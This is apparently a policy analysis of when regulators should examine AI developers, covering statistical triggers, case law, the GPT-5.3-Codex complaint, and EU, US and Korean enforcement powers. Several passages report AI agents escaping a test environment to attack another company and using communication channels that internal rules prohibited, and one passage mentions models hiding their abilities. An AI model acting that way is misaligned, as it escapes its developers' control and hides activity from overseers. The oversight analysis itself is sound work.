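In the illustration above, a developer with no signal against it has a 5 percent probability of misreporting, which is below the 10 percent threshold. One signal raises that probability to 46 percent, well above the threshold. A much weaker signal would also be enough, since one that is slightly more than twice as common among dishonest developers as among honest ones would raise the probability to 10 percent. If the assessment would avert harm of only 8, however, the threshold would be 63 percent, and the regulator would need both signals.

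Under the same rule, more intrusive steps need stronger grounds. If a letter with a few questions costs 0.5 and averts harm of 20, it is worth sending at a probability of 2.5 percent. If withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses rely on costs 40 and averts harm of 50, the threshold is 80 percent.

American states took increasingly serious steps after the Hugging Face attack. In early August, 15 attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter telling it to preserve everything relating to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Preserving evidence is a small burden on a company and prevents an irreversible loss. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026), which had joined the letter, announced a subpoena, a formal demand that OpenAI answer its investigators. California opened its own investigation and served a subpoena in September,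 then sued in November.

Requesting information before an assessment lowers the total cost only if the regulator can check the answers, because a dishonest developer may give a convincing false one. In the illustration, assessing all 700 flagged developers would cost 3,500. Suppose the regulator first sends each a letter costing 0.5, and the answers clear 300 of the 380 honest developers and none of the dishonest ones. That leaves 400 assessments, and the total cost falls to 2,350. If 30 dishonest developers are also cleared, the regulator carries out 30 fewer assessments but fails to prevent harm worth 1,500. Counting that harm, the total is 3,700, which is more than the cost of assessing everyone.

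### When the harm could be catastrophic

The rule becomes unstable when the harm is enormous and nobody knows how likely it is. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Suppose an assessment costs $5 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss if one were coming. Most breaches would never lead to such a loss, so the regulator has to guess how many would.

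If one breach in ten would cause serious harm, assessing a developer in breach averts $100 million of harm on average, and an assessment is worthwhile once the probability of a breach reaches 5 percent. If one in a hundred would, that threshold rises to 50 percent, and a single signal that puts the probability at 46 percent falls just short. If one in a thousand would, the average harm averted is $1 million, and an assessment is not worth its cost even when a breach is certain. Experts disagree by at least this much about many AI risks, so the threshold depends mainly on the share of breaches assumed to cause serious harm.

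A regulator needs a stronger reason to examine a particular developer than being unable to rule out a danger. No developer can rule out every catastrophe, so that standard would cover all of them. It is sensible for a company choosing precautions for its own product, and OpenAI did something like this with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had reached the "High" level of hacking ability in its own safety rules, but it applied the safeguards for that level because it could not rule out the possibility.

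A better approach is to repeat the calculation under several assumptions that informed people hold. If escalation is justified under nearly all of them, the regulator can proceed. If the answer depends on the assumption, the regulator should spend money on narrowing the range before spending more on an assessment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) argues that governments should use modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened. For instance, a simulated attack could show whether a missing safeguard would make any difference.

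The greater the possible harm, the less evidence a regulator should require before it escalates, and at some level of harm it should require none. At that level, the rule gives the regulator no reason to choose one developer over another, so it should examine all of them on the same terms and defend doing so as a general policy.

### What courts require

US courts accept both kinds of justification for an inspection. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a San Francisco tenant refused to let housing inspectors into his home without a warrant. The Supreme Court agreed that they needed one, but allowed them to get it using reasonable general standards, such as the time since the last inspection, the type of building or the condition of the area. They did not have to suspect a fault in that particular home. The justices set this standard by weighing the need for inspections against the intrusion,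 much as the cost rule does.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a federal safety inspector visited an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. The agency had received no complaint about the business, and the owner turned the inspector away. The Supreme Court again required a warrant, which the agency could get either by presenting specific evidence of a violation or by showing that it had selected the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as how often it meant to inspect each type of industry.

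A numerical trigger could qualify either as specific evidence or as a neutral plan. To use it as specific evidence, the regulator would present the discrepancy and show how rarely honest developers produce one that large. It would not have to prove that a breach was more likely than not, because the court requires less here than it would for a criminal search. To use it as a neutral plan, the regulator would publish the formula in advance and apply it to every covered developer. Officials would undermine that justification if they chose which companies to retest, or set the tolerance after seeing the scores.

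Both cases are about entering private premises, and the standard for demanding documents is lower. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court allowed an agency to demand reports just to assure itself that a company was obeying the law. A US regulator could therefore request information based on a discrepancy that would not justify an inspection.

EU competition law requires stronger evidence. The European Commission can search the offices of companies it suspects of fixing prices, but EU courts require it to have "sufficiently serious indications" of an infringement first. These need not prove the case, and judges consider them together, so several modest indications may be enough. A neutral inspection plan is not enough on its own, because the suspicion has to concern the company under inspection.

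The suspicion also limits what inspectors may look for. In the *Nexans* case (2012), the EU's General Court found that the Commission had good grounds to suspect a cartel in high-voltage underground and underwater cables but not in other cables, and annulled the rest of its inspection order. The Commission must also properly record the evidence for its suspicion. In 2023 the Court of Justice annulled inspections of the French supermarket groups Intermarché and Casino because the Commission had not done so for its interviews with suppliers.

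It is unclear whether judges will apply this standard to AI, because the AI Act has its own grounds for evaluations. If they do, a trigger should count as one indication among several. The regulator would need to keep its calculations, explain why the innocent causes were unlikely, and confine the assessment to the matter in doubt. For example, a gap in hacking scores would not justify searching a developer's records of training data.

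### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project made what may have been the first public allegation that a developer had broken SB 53. The law, which had taken effect in January, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and forbids misleading statements about whether they are following it.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February as the first model it treated as "High" in hacking ability under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The Midas Project argued that the framework required safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

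OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied. It bases its defence on a note in the system card, where it concedes that the framework's wording is "ambiguous" and could suggest that High hacking ability alone requires the safeguards for internal use. OpenAI says it meant to require them only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the capacity to work independently for long periods. It concluded from substitute tests and its own experts' judgement that the model had not shown such autonomy.

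Critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not seem ambiguous to him. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another outside reading, also says that High hacking ability triggers the requirement for these safeguards in large-scale internal use, but adds "probably", which gives some support to OpenAI's claim of ambiguity. The Midas Project said OpenAI could not show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on a measure of autonomous work.

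The system card contains evidence for each side. OpenAI admits that it has no robust test of long-range autonomy. It also reports that the model passed 80 percent of its simulated network attacks, compared with 53 percent for the previous coding model, and interprets the results as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the separate multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it.

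A numerical trigger would not have helped, because the two sides disagree about the meaning of a sentence and about an ability that OpenAI cannot yet measure well. They disagree less about the safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring of internal use took place after the event, and that this would be inadequate under the stricter requirement. A breach is therefore likely if the Midas Project's reading is right, while under OpenAI's reading the case depends on how well its substitute tests measured autonomy.

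A regulator also should not treat the Midas Project and Calvin as two independent signals. They read the same documents, so anything misleading in them probably misled both. The Hugging Face attack adds little evidence, because it involved later, experimental models. New information would have to come from inside OpenAI. The least demanding useful step would be to request drafts and messages from before the release, which could show how staff understood the rule when they wrote it and when they first noticed the ambiguity. If these did not settle the issue, the regulator would have specific grounds for an assessment limited to the model's autonomy and the safeguards around its internal use.

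No official finding on the complaint is known. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office's November lawsuit relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The Los Angeles Times' account of the lawsuit includes nothing about GPT-5.3-Codex.

In September the Midas Project further alleged that OpenAI had left out risk ratings for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra that a newer company framework promised, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026). OpenAI again denied a breach, saying that it still manages the gravest risks through its older framework and that the newer one explains how its practices meet legal requirements. This complaint is easier to check because a regulator can compare the ratings promised in one document with those published in another.

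## What do today's AI laws allow, and on what grounds?

A regulator can examine a developer only if the law gives it the power, however strong its evidence. As of late 2026, the EU has the most detailed procedure for examining large AI models, and its AI Office can use much of it without suspecting a violation. American states rely mainly on reports, audits and lawsuits. South Korea's law ties examinations most directly to suspected violations, but its fines are small.

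### Complaints and whistleblowers in the EU

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. In the meantime, the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues", informal talks about how developers assess and reduce risks. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it still turns to these talks first and may use its formal powers when they are not sufficient.

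Whistleblowers can also alert the AI Office to a possible breach. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a reporting tool for engineers, contractors and others with a professional connection to a developer. They can write in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names.

Companies that build products on another developer's model have a separate channel for complaining that the developer has infringed Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, which contain the main duties of model developers. The European Commission published the instructions, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), two days before the enforcement powers took effect. A complainant must identify itself, set out a reasoned case and attach evidence where it can. Mondaq notes that a well-supported complaint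 can give the AI Office the factual basis for an inquiry. The complaint does not itself establish a breach. If the Commission opens proceedings because of the complaint and wants to close them, it must first hear the complainant.

Everyone else can use a general complaints form, but it covers AI systems, such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool, and not the models inside them. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55. An outside group that found a contradiction in a developer's safety report, as the Midas Project did in California, would therefore have no official way to complain in the EU. It could still write to the AI Office informally or go to the press. Under *Article 89*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office may monitor developers on its own initiative, without waiting for a formal complaint.

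### Alerts from the scientific panel

EU legislators also created a panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office. The panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, and can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a particular model. *Article 90*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, allows an alert when the panel has "reason to suspect" that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk.

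This is a low standard of evidence, but the suspicion has to concern the model, not its developer's honesty. A false statement would support an alert only if it concealed a danger or the model's true category. Suppose a developer declares that training used 9 × 10^24 operations, but hardware records suggest 1.5 × 10^25. The gap exceeds the Commission's 30 percent margin, and the higher figure is above the threshold of 10^25. The panel would have reason to suspect that the model belongs in the stricter category.

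The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 of the 60, to issue an alert, because of its possible consequences for the developer. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons. Once the AI Office considers the alert complete, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. It may close the alert without acting.

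The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. The request needs the support of only a third of the members, or 20, but the expert in charge must show that the panel's task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office may refuse. If it agrees, only the expert in charge and the contributors to that task, normally two, may see the answers.

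This last rule could make alerts harder to issue. If 20 members obtained documents that confirmed their fears, they would still need 11 more votes, and nearly everyone voting would have to rely on a colleague's account of documents they had not seen. The confidentiality protects trade secrets but weakens the evidence available to the majority.

These votes are the closest thing in the EU procedure to a numerical trigger. They show how many experts are worried, though the experts may have different reasons.

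### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission may demand the documents developers must keep, and any further information it needs to check compliance. It does not have to suspect a breach. In each request, it must state the legal basis and purpose, specify what the developer should provide and by when, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer may reply through lawyers but remains responsible for what they write.

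The Commission can therefore use the same power to survey every developer or to follow up a discrepancy at one. Before the power took effect, Christoph (2026) suggested in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* asking every developer that had signed the EU's code of practice to show how it was keeping its commitments. The code is a voluntary set of detailed methods for complying with the Act. He argued that a survey would reveal gaps early, whereas waiting for a failure would make the AI Office a reactive regulator.

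Developers that have not signed the code can expect more requests, according to the Commission's guidelines. The AI Office knows less about these developers and so has more to ask. Refusing to sign is not a breach, and a developer may have a good method of its own. Missing information triggers this closer supervision, which involves no accusation.

### Model evaluations

The AI Office comes closest to a verification assessment when it evaluates a model under Article 92. It must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives. It may then evaluate the model only if its Article 91 requests produced insufficient information or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, "in particular" after a qualified alert. The Office can therefore evaluate a model without having received an alert.

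Neither ground requires proof or even suspicion of wrongdoing, and this is mostly a strength. The evidence that would prove a breach is usually inside the company, so a regulator that needed proof first could rarely investigate. The AI Office can also evaluate a model that worries its experts even though the developer has been honest. And because an evaluation does not imply guilt, it should do less damage to an innocent developer's reputation.

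The weakness is that Article 92 doesn't define "insufficient". Information is clearly insufficient if the developer has left a question unanswered. It may also be insufficient if two documents contradict each other, or if the documents are complete and consistent but can't establish how the model behaves. Under that last reading, the AI Office could evaluate almost any model, because documents rarely establish this. If only missing or contradictory answers count, a developer could avoid an evaluation of its compliance by sending answers that are complete and consistent but false.

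It would help if the AI Office announced that it will treat information as insufficient when a discrepancy exceeds a stated tolerance and the developer's explanation fails a retest. Developers would know what to expect, and an outside measurement could still catch a developer that lied consistently. The current wording would allow such a rule but does not require one.

Article 92 also leaves the decision to the AI Office, which "may" evaluate a model but never has to. This discretion matters because large developers have powerful allies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. If the AI Office ignored strong evidence to avoid a trade dispute, nobody could point to a rule it had broken. It is sensible that Article 92 does not require proof of wrongdoing,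 but the lack of published criteria in its place leaves a gap.

### What the Commission may see

Before August 2026, the European Commission could only request access to AI models, and developers were free to refuse. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for computer security work, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to its Mythos model.

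The Commission can now demand access, and its own Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 makes that power unusually broad. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but it may include:

- the connection through which customers' software uses the model;
- the source code, and the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training;
- the computers on which the model runs;
- the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it is working;
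- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

The Commission may also specify how fast the connection must be, and developers may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can order a developer to switch off logs of what the evaluators do. With those logs, the developer could read the test questions as they were asked and adjust the model before the next round.

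The Commission's powers over AI models are narrower than its powers over AI systems in at least one respect. Mondaq reports that the AI Office can inspect a company's premises and interview people when it investigates certain AI systems, including those built by the developer of the underlying model. Article 92, which covers evaluations of models, mentions neither power. The AI Office might therefore be able to interview the staff who built a chatbot but not those who trained its underlying model, though it can still send the company written questions about both.

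The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation, choosing them from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contract with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would be hard to apply because people who can test the most advanced models often learned by doing so for developers, and Christoph says there are few qualified independent evaluators. The experts must protect confidential information, and the developer may object to them in writing.

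### Orders and fines

The Commission needs stronger grounds to change what a developer does than to examine it, but more severe measures do not always require stronger grounds. *Article 93* allows three kinds of measure where "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may tell a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright. It may demand better safeguards if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It may also restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

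Article 93 expressly requires an evaluation first only when the Commission demands better safeguards. It sets no specific condition for withdrawing a model, though that is far more drastic. In practice, the Commission would have to show that no milder measure would be enough, and an evaluation would be the obvious way to show it. If a developer offers to add safeguards, the Commission may end the matter by making the offer legally binding and declaring that it has no further grounds for action.

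The Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 allows this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures do require evidence of wrongdoing, in the form of a "prima facie finding" of an infringement, meaning that the evidence suggests a breach on first examination. A gap between two test scores would probably not be enough, because different test settings could explain it. A developer's failure to meet its duty to report a serious incident would be much better evidence.

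Fines have the strictest requirement. Under *Article 101*, the Commission must find that the developer infringed the Act intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. Article 101 sets the same 3 percent limit for developers that withhold information or access, although Christoph gives the limit for them as 1 percent.

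A developer can therefore be fined for refusing an evaluation even if the evaluation would have cleared it. This makes a weak trigger more useful, since the AI Office does not have to prove its original suspicion to punish obstruction. It also makes a badly designed trigger worse for honest developers, who must comply with unreasonable demands or go to court.

The Commission may reopen proceedings if it closed them based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly.

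### The first requests, August to December 2026

The Commission began using these powers within weeks, but published accounts disagree about whether it first requested information on 24 or 29 August. Only the earlier date fits, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, which Boursorama (2026) places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

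Accounts also differ on which companies received which questions. The Commission said on 1 September that it had written to more than thirty companies, mainly about safety and copyright, but did not say how many it had contacted about each. Mondaq reports that all of the thirty-plus companies were asked about copyright. Both accounts could be roughly right if only a handful of developers received the safety questions, but the Commission's statement supports only the combined total.

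Missing documents prompted the copyright questions, whereas the safety questions were closer to the survey that Christoph had recommended. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the Commission asked how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give outside testers, and whether they act on the testers' recommendations. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but on 9 October Virkkunen told a group of news agencies that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

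Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents on 6 November. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported an approach about these incidents in October. Virkkunen's date is safer to rely on because she spoke on the record, although there may have been two rounds of questions. The Commission also asked which models had behaved this way. Virkkunen added that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. If so, an incident may be missing from a developer's report because of poor monitoring rather than concealment.

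In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. No evaluation under Article 92 and no formal proceeding had been publicly confirmed by then.

If the Commission opens proceedings, it may never evaluate the models. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 does not require an evaluation for proceedings, and the main questions in this case are about what happened in past tests. The Commission could answer them better from old logs and internal messages than from new tests.

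Whether the Act applies at all is a harder question, because it exempts research. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not enforce the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the incidents could show that the developers failed to assess risks properly during internal research. To use the official's argument, the Commission has to show effects in Europe, which may be why it asked the companies which incidents took place there. To use the other argument, it needs records of what the developers expected before the tests began.

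The AI Office may also lack the staff to examine many models. Christoph calls it significantly under-resourced and cites the research group Pour Demain's recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office is trying to depend less on developers, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments. If it finishes them, it will be able to produce a second value to compare with the developer's, which a trigger based on discrepancies needs.

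### California's SB 53

Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and members of the public can report them too. Neither report gives the office the power to examine the model. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation.

California's attorney general can still demand documents on suspicion, using general powers to investigate possible violations of state law. Rob Bonta used these powers to subpoena OpenAI. The attorney general decides whether to issue a subpoena, and a judge decides what happens if the company refuses. These powers are much less tailored to examining AI models than those in Article 92. SB 53 does not provide for access to a model's weights or for appointing technical experts, so the attorney general has to get these through litigation or by agreement.

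The Hugging Face attack also exposed a possible gap in the routine reports. Many people would call an AI system's escape from a test and attack on another company a critical safety incident, but SB 53 defines the term narrowly. It covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
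- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

One could argue that the attack fell outside the duty to report. It is not known to have killed or injured anyone, which rules out the definitions that require death or injury, and it did not cause damage on the scale of the law's catastrophic risks. On the remaining ground, deception, OpenAI could say that its agents broke into someone else's computers but did not deceive OpenAI, and that they did so during an evaluation of hacking skill.

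A counterargument is that the exception for evaluations may not apply, because a test of hacking skill is not designed to make a model deceive its own developer. etailment reports that OpenAI's models used communication channels that internal rules prohibited. The internal records might establish whether the models concealed this from OpenAI and whether it showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The argument for a gap is strong on the first three definitions but uncertain on the last.

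For a regulator that relies on triggers, the law's definition of a reportable incident matters more than whether OpenAI owed one particular report. If a law requires reports only after someone has died or been hurt, a developer can lawfully leave near misses unreported, and the regulator can't treat the lack of a report as a discrepancy. It would have to learn of near misses from the victim, employees or the press. A broader definition would give the regulator more to compare, but also many reports of minor faults.

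Two California bills from 2025 dealt more with who should examine AI developers than with when. As introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify models. Developers could choose whether to apply, and those that did would have gained some protection from lawsuits. A certifying body could have withdrawn a developer's certification if the developer fell short, so evidence of a problem could have had consequences, but only for developers that had volunteered. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report an auditor's misconduct, but no power to order an audit of a suspected developer.

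### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that it would create an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish yearly reports. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to file a required report or makes a false statement, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A permanent office with technical staff would be better able than a prosecutor to notice a discrepancy, but its announced task is to assess large developers in general, whether or not there is evidence against a particular one.

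Among the states, Illinois comes closest to requiring an independent examination. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires yearly audits by an auditor the developer chooses, whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing. If the auditor reports that the developer has not substantially complied, the attorney general has a documented reason to investigate and perhaps to sue.

An auditor who reads the original test logs may also find a score that differs from the published one. This would be better evidence than a regulator's retest, because both scores would come from the same test. But a developer that begins to mislead the public just after one audit may not be audited again for most of a year.

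No federal law fills these gaps yet. The FRONTIER Act is a proposal, and the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. A company that signed the accord may agree to an examination, but the accord gives no official the legal power to order one.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

Unlike the American laws, South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, expressly allows the government to examine a company because of a suspected violation. Under Article 40, the Minister of Science and ICT may demand material from an AI company or send officials to investigate after discovering or suspecting a violation of certain duties, or after receiving a report or complaint. Officials may enter the company's premises and inspect its books, documents and other material. If they find a violation, the minister can order the company to stop or correct it.

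The same power covers duties that include meeting safety requirements for very large models, labelling AI-generated content, and managing systems that have a high impact on people's lives. The safety requirements apply to models that meet the government's threshold of 10^26 operations and other conditions.

The Korean approach is easier to understand than the European one. A company knows that officials need a suspicion or a complaint, and it can ask what the suspicion or complaint was. But the Korean Act doesn't specify how strong the suspicion must be, and an anonymous complaint might be enough, just as a leaked test log might. The minister would also have a weaker basis for examining a dangerous model whose developer had complied with every rule, a case that Article 92 of the EU AI Act covers.

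A company that ignores a corrective order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. Publicity and the loss of government business would matter far more to a developer with billions in revenue.

In the table, "trigger" means the ground for examining a particular developer, including grounds that involve no suspicion.

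| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Decision-maker | Access | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate | AI Office, after consulting the AI Board | Documents, source code, weights and employee-level access | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model |
| California: SB 53 | No examination power of its own; suspicion can lead to a general state investigation | Attorney general, with courts enforcing subpoenas | Mainly documents and answers | $1 million per violation |
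| New York: RAISE Act, from 2027 | General oversight of large developers | Oversight office for assessments; attorney general for lawsuits | Mainly the developer's reports | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois: SB 315, audits from 2028 | A yearly date, without suspicion | Set by law; the developer hires the auditor | Unredacted documents for the auditor | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
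| South Korea: AI Basic Act | A discovered or suspected violation, a report or a complaint | Minister of Science and ICT | Documents, other material and business premises | 30 million won for ignoring a corrective order |

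## How would a numerical trigger be calculated?

A numerical trigger compares a discrepancy with the differences that chance alone would produce. Choices that look like technical details can determine whether the same discrepancy sets off the trigger or falls well short of it.

A developer reports that its model complied with 20 of 1,000 harmful requests, or 2 percent. The regulator sends the same model 1,000 comparable requests under the same rules and finds that it complies with 45, or 4.5 percent. The discrepancy is 2.5 percentage points.

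Both figures are estimates, because another 1,000 requests of the same kind would probably give a slightly different percentage. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For the difference between two percentages it is

standard error = √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000 + 0.045 × 0.955 / 1,000) = 0.0079, or 0.79 percentage points

The regulator divides the discrepancy by the standard error to get the test statistic:

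2.5 / 0.79 = 3.16

The discrepancy is therefore about three times as large as a typical chance difference. If the model's true rate were the same in both tests, a gap at least this large would appear about once in 630 comparisons. Statisticians conventionally call a difference significant if the statistic is above 1.96, which happens by chance 5 percent of the time. A trigger set at 1.96 would fire in this case. The 1 in 630 figure is not the probability that the developer is honest, because that also depends on how common misreporting is.

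### How many requests each side needs

If each side had sent only 100 requests and got the same percentages, the standard error would be 2.5 points and the statistic 1.0. A gap that large would occur by chance about a third of the time, so the trigger would not fire.

A regulator can work out beforehand how many requests it needs. It chooses the power, which is the probability that the trigger fires when a gap of a given size is real. For 80 percent power, the number on each side is

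n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.045 × 0.955) / 0.025² = about 785

The 0.84 comes from choosing a power of 80 percent. With 1,000 requests on each side the power is 88 percent, and with 100 it is only 17 percent.

The regulator can't always make up for a developer's small sample by testing more. If the developer had sent only 100 requests, its figure would have a standard error of 1.4 points. Even if the regulator sent unlimited requests, the statistic could not exceed 2.5 / 1.4 = 1.79. A developer could therefore make a flattering figure hard to challenge by testing as little as possible, so the rules need to set a minimum number of requests.

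These formulas are valid only if the requests are independent trials. Many test sets contain several wordings of the same question, and a model that refuses one wording tends to refuse the others. Suppose the 1,000 requests are 100 questions in ten wordings each. If the model treats all ten wordings of each question alike, the regulator has learned only as much as it would from 100 requests, and the correct statistic is 1.0.

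This mistake is common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small. Correcting an error of that size would cut the statistic from 3.16 to between 1.3 and 1.9, and the trigger would no longer fire. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results, reports that the correct standard error can be more than three times the usual one. To avoid this, the regulator should measure variation between whole questions rather than between wordings.

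If both sides use the same requests, the regulator can get more information from the same number of requests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing results question by question. Suppose 15 of the developer's 20 compliances are also among the regulator's 45. Their results then differ on only 35 requests, the standard error falls to 0.59 points, and the statistic rises to 4.3. The regulator could demand the developer's original requests, but it should also use new ones in case the developer has trained the model on the old ones.

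Asking each question several times and averaging the answers also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that the variation in a model's answers to the same question is typically larger than the variation due to the choice of questions.

### Mistakes in grading

A large sample does not correct the mistakes of a faulty grader, which is often another AI model. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the effect as

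measured rate = false-positive rate + (true-positive rate - false-positive rate) × true rate

The true-positive rate is the share of compliant responses that the grader recognises, and the false-positive rate is the share of refusals that it marks as compliant. Suppose the model complies with 2 percent of requests, and the grader recognises all of these but also marks 2.6 percent of refusals as compliant. The measured rate is then 2.6 + 0.974 × 2 = 4.5 percent. The grader's errors would account for the whole discrepancy, and testing more requests would only make the false result look more certain.

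Feng and colleagues have people label a small sample of answers. They then use those labels to estimate the grader's error rates, and adjust the threshold for the uncertainty in those estimates. In the example, a quicker first check is for people to read the 45 answers that the grader marked as compliance. If 25 turn out to be refusals, the discrepancy disappears. They should also read some of the other 955 answers, in case the grader missed any compliance.

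### Adding a tolerance

A regulator that accepts differences of up to 1 point subtracts that tolerance before dividing:

(2.5 - 1) / 0.79 = 1.90

The result is just under 1.96, so the trigger does not fire. The tolerance also makes real gaps harder to detect. Detecting a gap of 2.5 points with 80 percent power would now take about 2,200 requests on each side, nearly three times as many as before.

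The bar of 1.96 covers differences in either direction. A regulator that is concerned only when its own rate is higher can use a one-sided test, which has a bar of 1.645 for the same 5 percent false-alarm rate. The statistic of 1.90 passes 1.645 but not 1.96, so whether the developer has to answer questions depends on which test the regulator uses.

Instead of a fixed tolerance, the regulator can measure how much honest results vary and include this in the standard error. England's health regulator did so when it compared hospitals, as Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012) explain in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*. Hospitals' results often varied more than chance could explain, partly because hospitals treat different kinds of patients. Differences between test harnesses would have a similar effect on AI developers' scores. An adapted version of the formula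 is

statistic = discrepancy / √(standard error² + extra variation²)

Suppose a trial among honest testers shows a variation of 1 point beyond what chance explains. The statistic is then 2.5 / √(0.79² + 1²) = 1.96, almost exactly at the threshold. More requests would reduce only the standard error of 0.79, so the statistic could never exceed 2.5. The regulator would have to make the tests more alike to get a clearer answer.

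### Comparing many measures

A regulator that compares 20 measures at the 5 percent level has 20 chances of a false alarm. If the measures are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 - 0.95^20 = 64 percent

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent false-alarm rate by the number of measures. Each measure then has a rate of 0.25 percent, and the threshold rises from 1.96 to 3.02. The original statistic of 3.16 still exceeds it.

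It passes narrowly, though, and another regulator testing the same model might well get a lower figure. With 1,000 requests on each side and a bar of 3.02, the trigger would detect a real gap of 2.5 points only 55 percent of the time. To detect it 80 percent of the time, each side would need about 1,500 requests. Adding the 1-point tolerance raises that number to more than 4,000.

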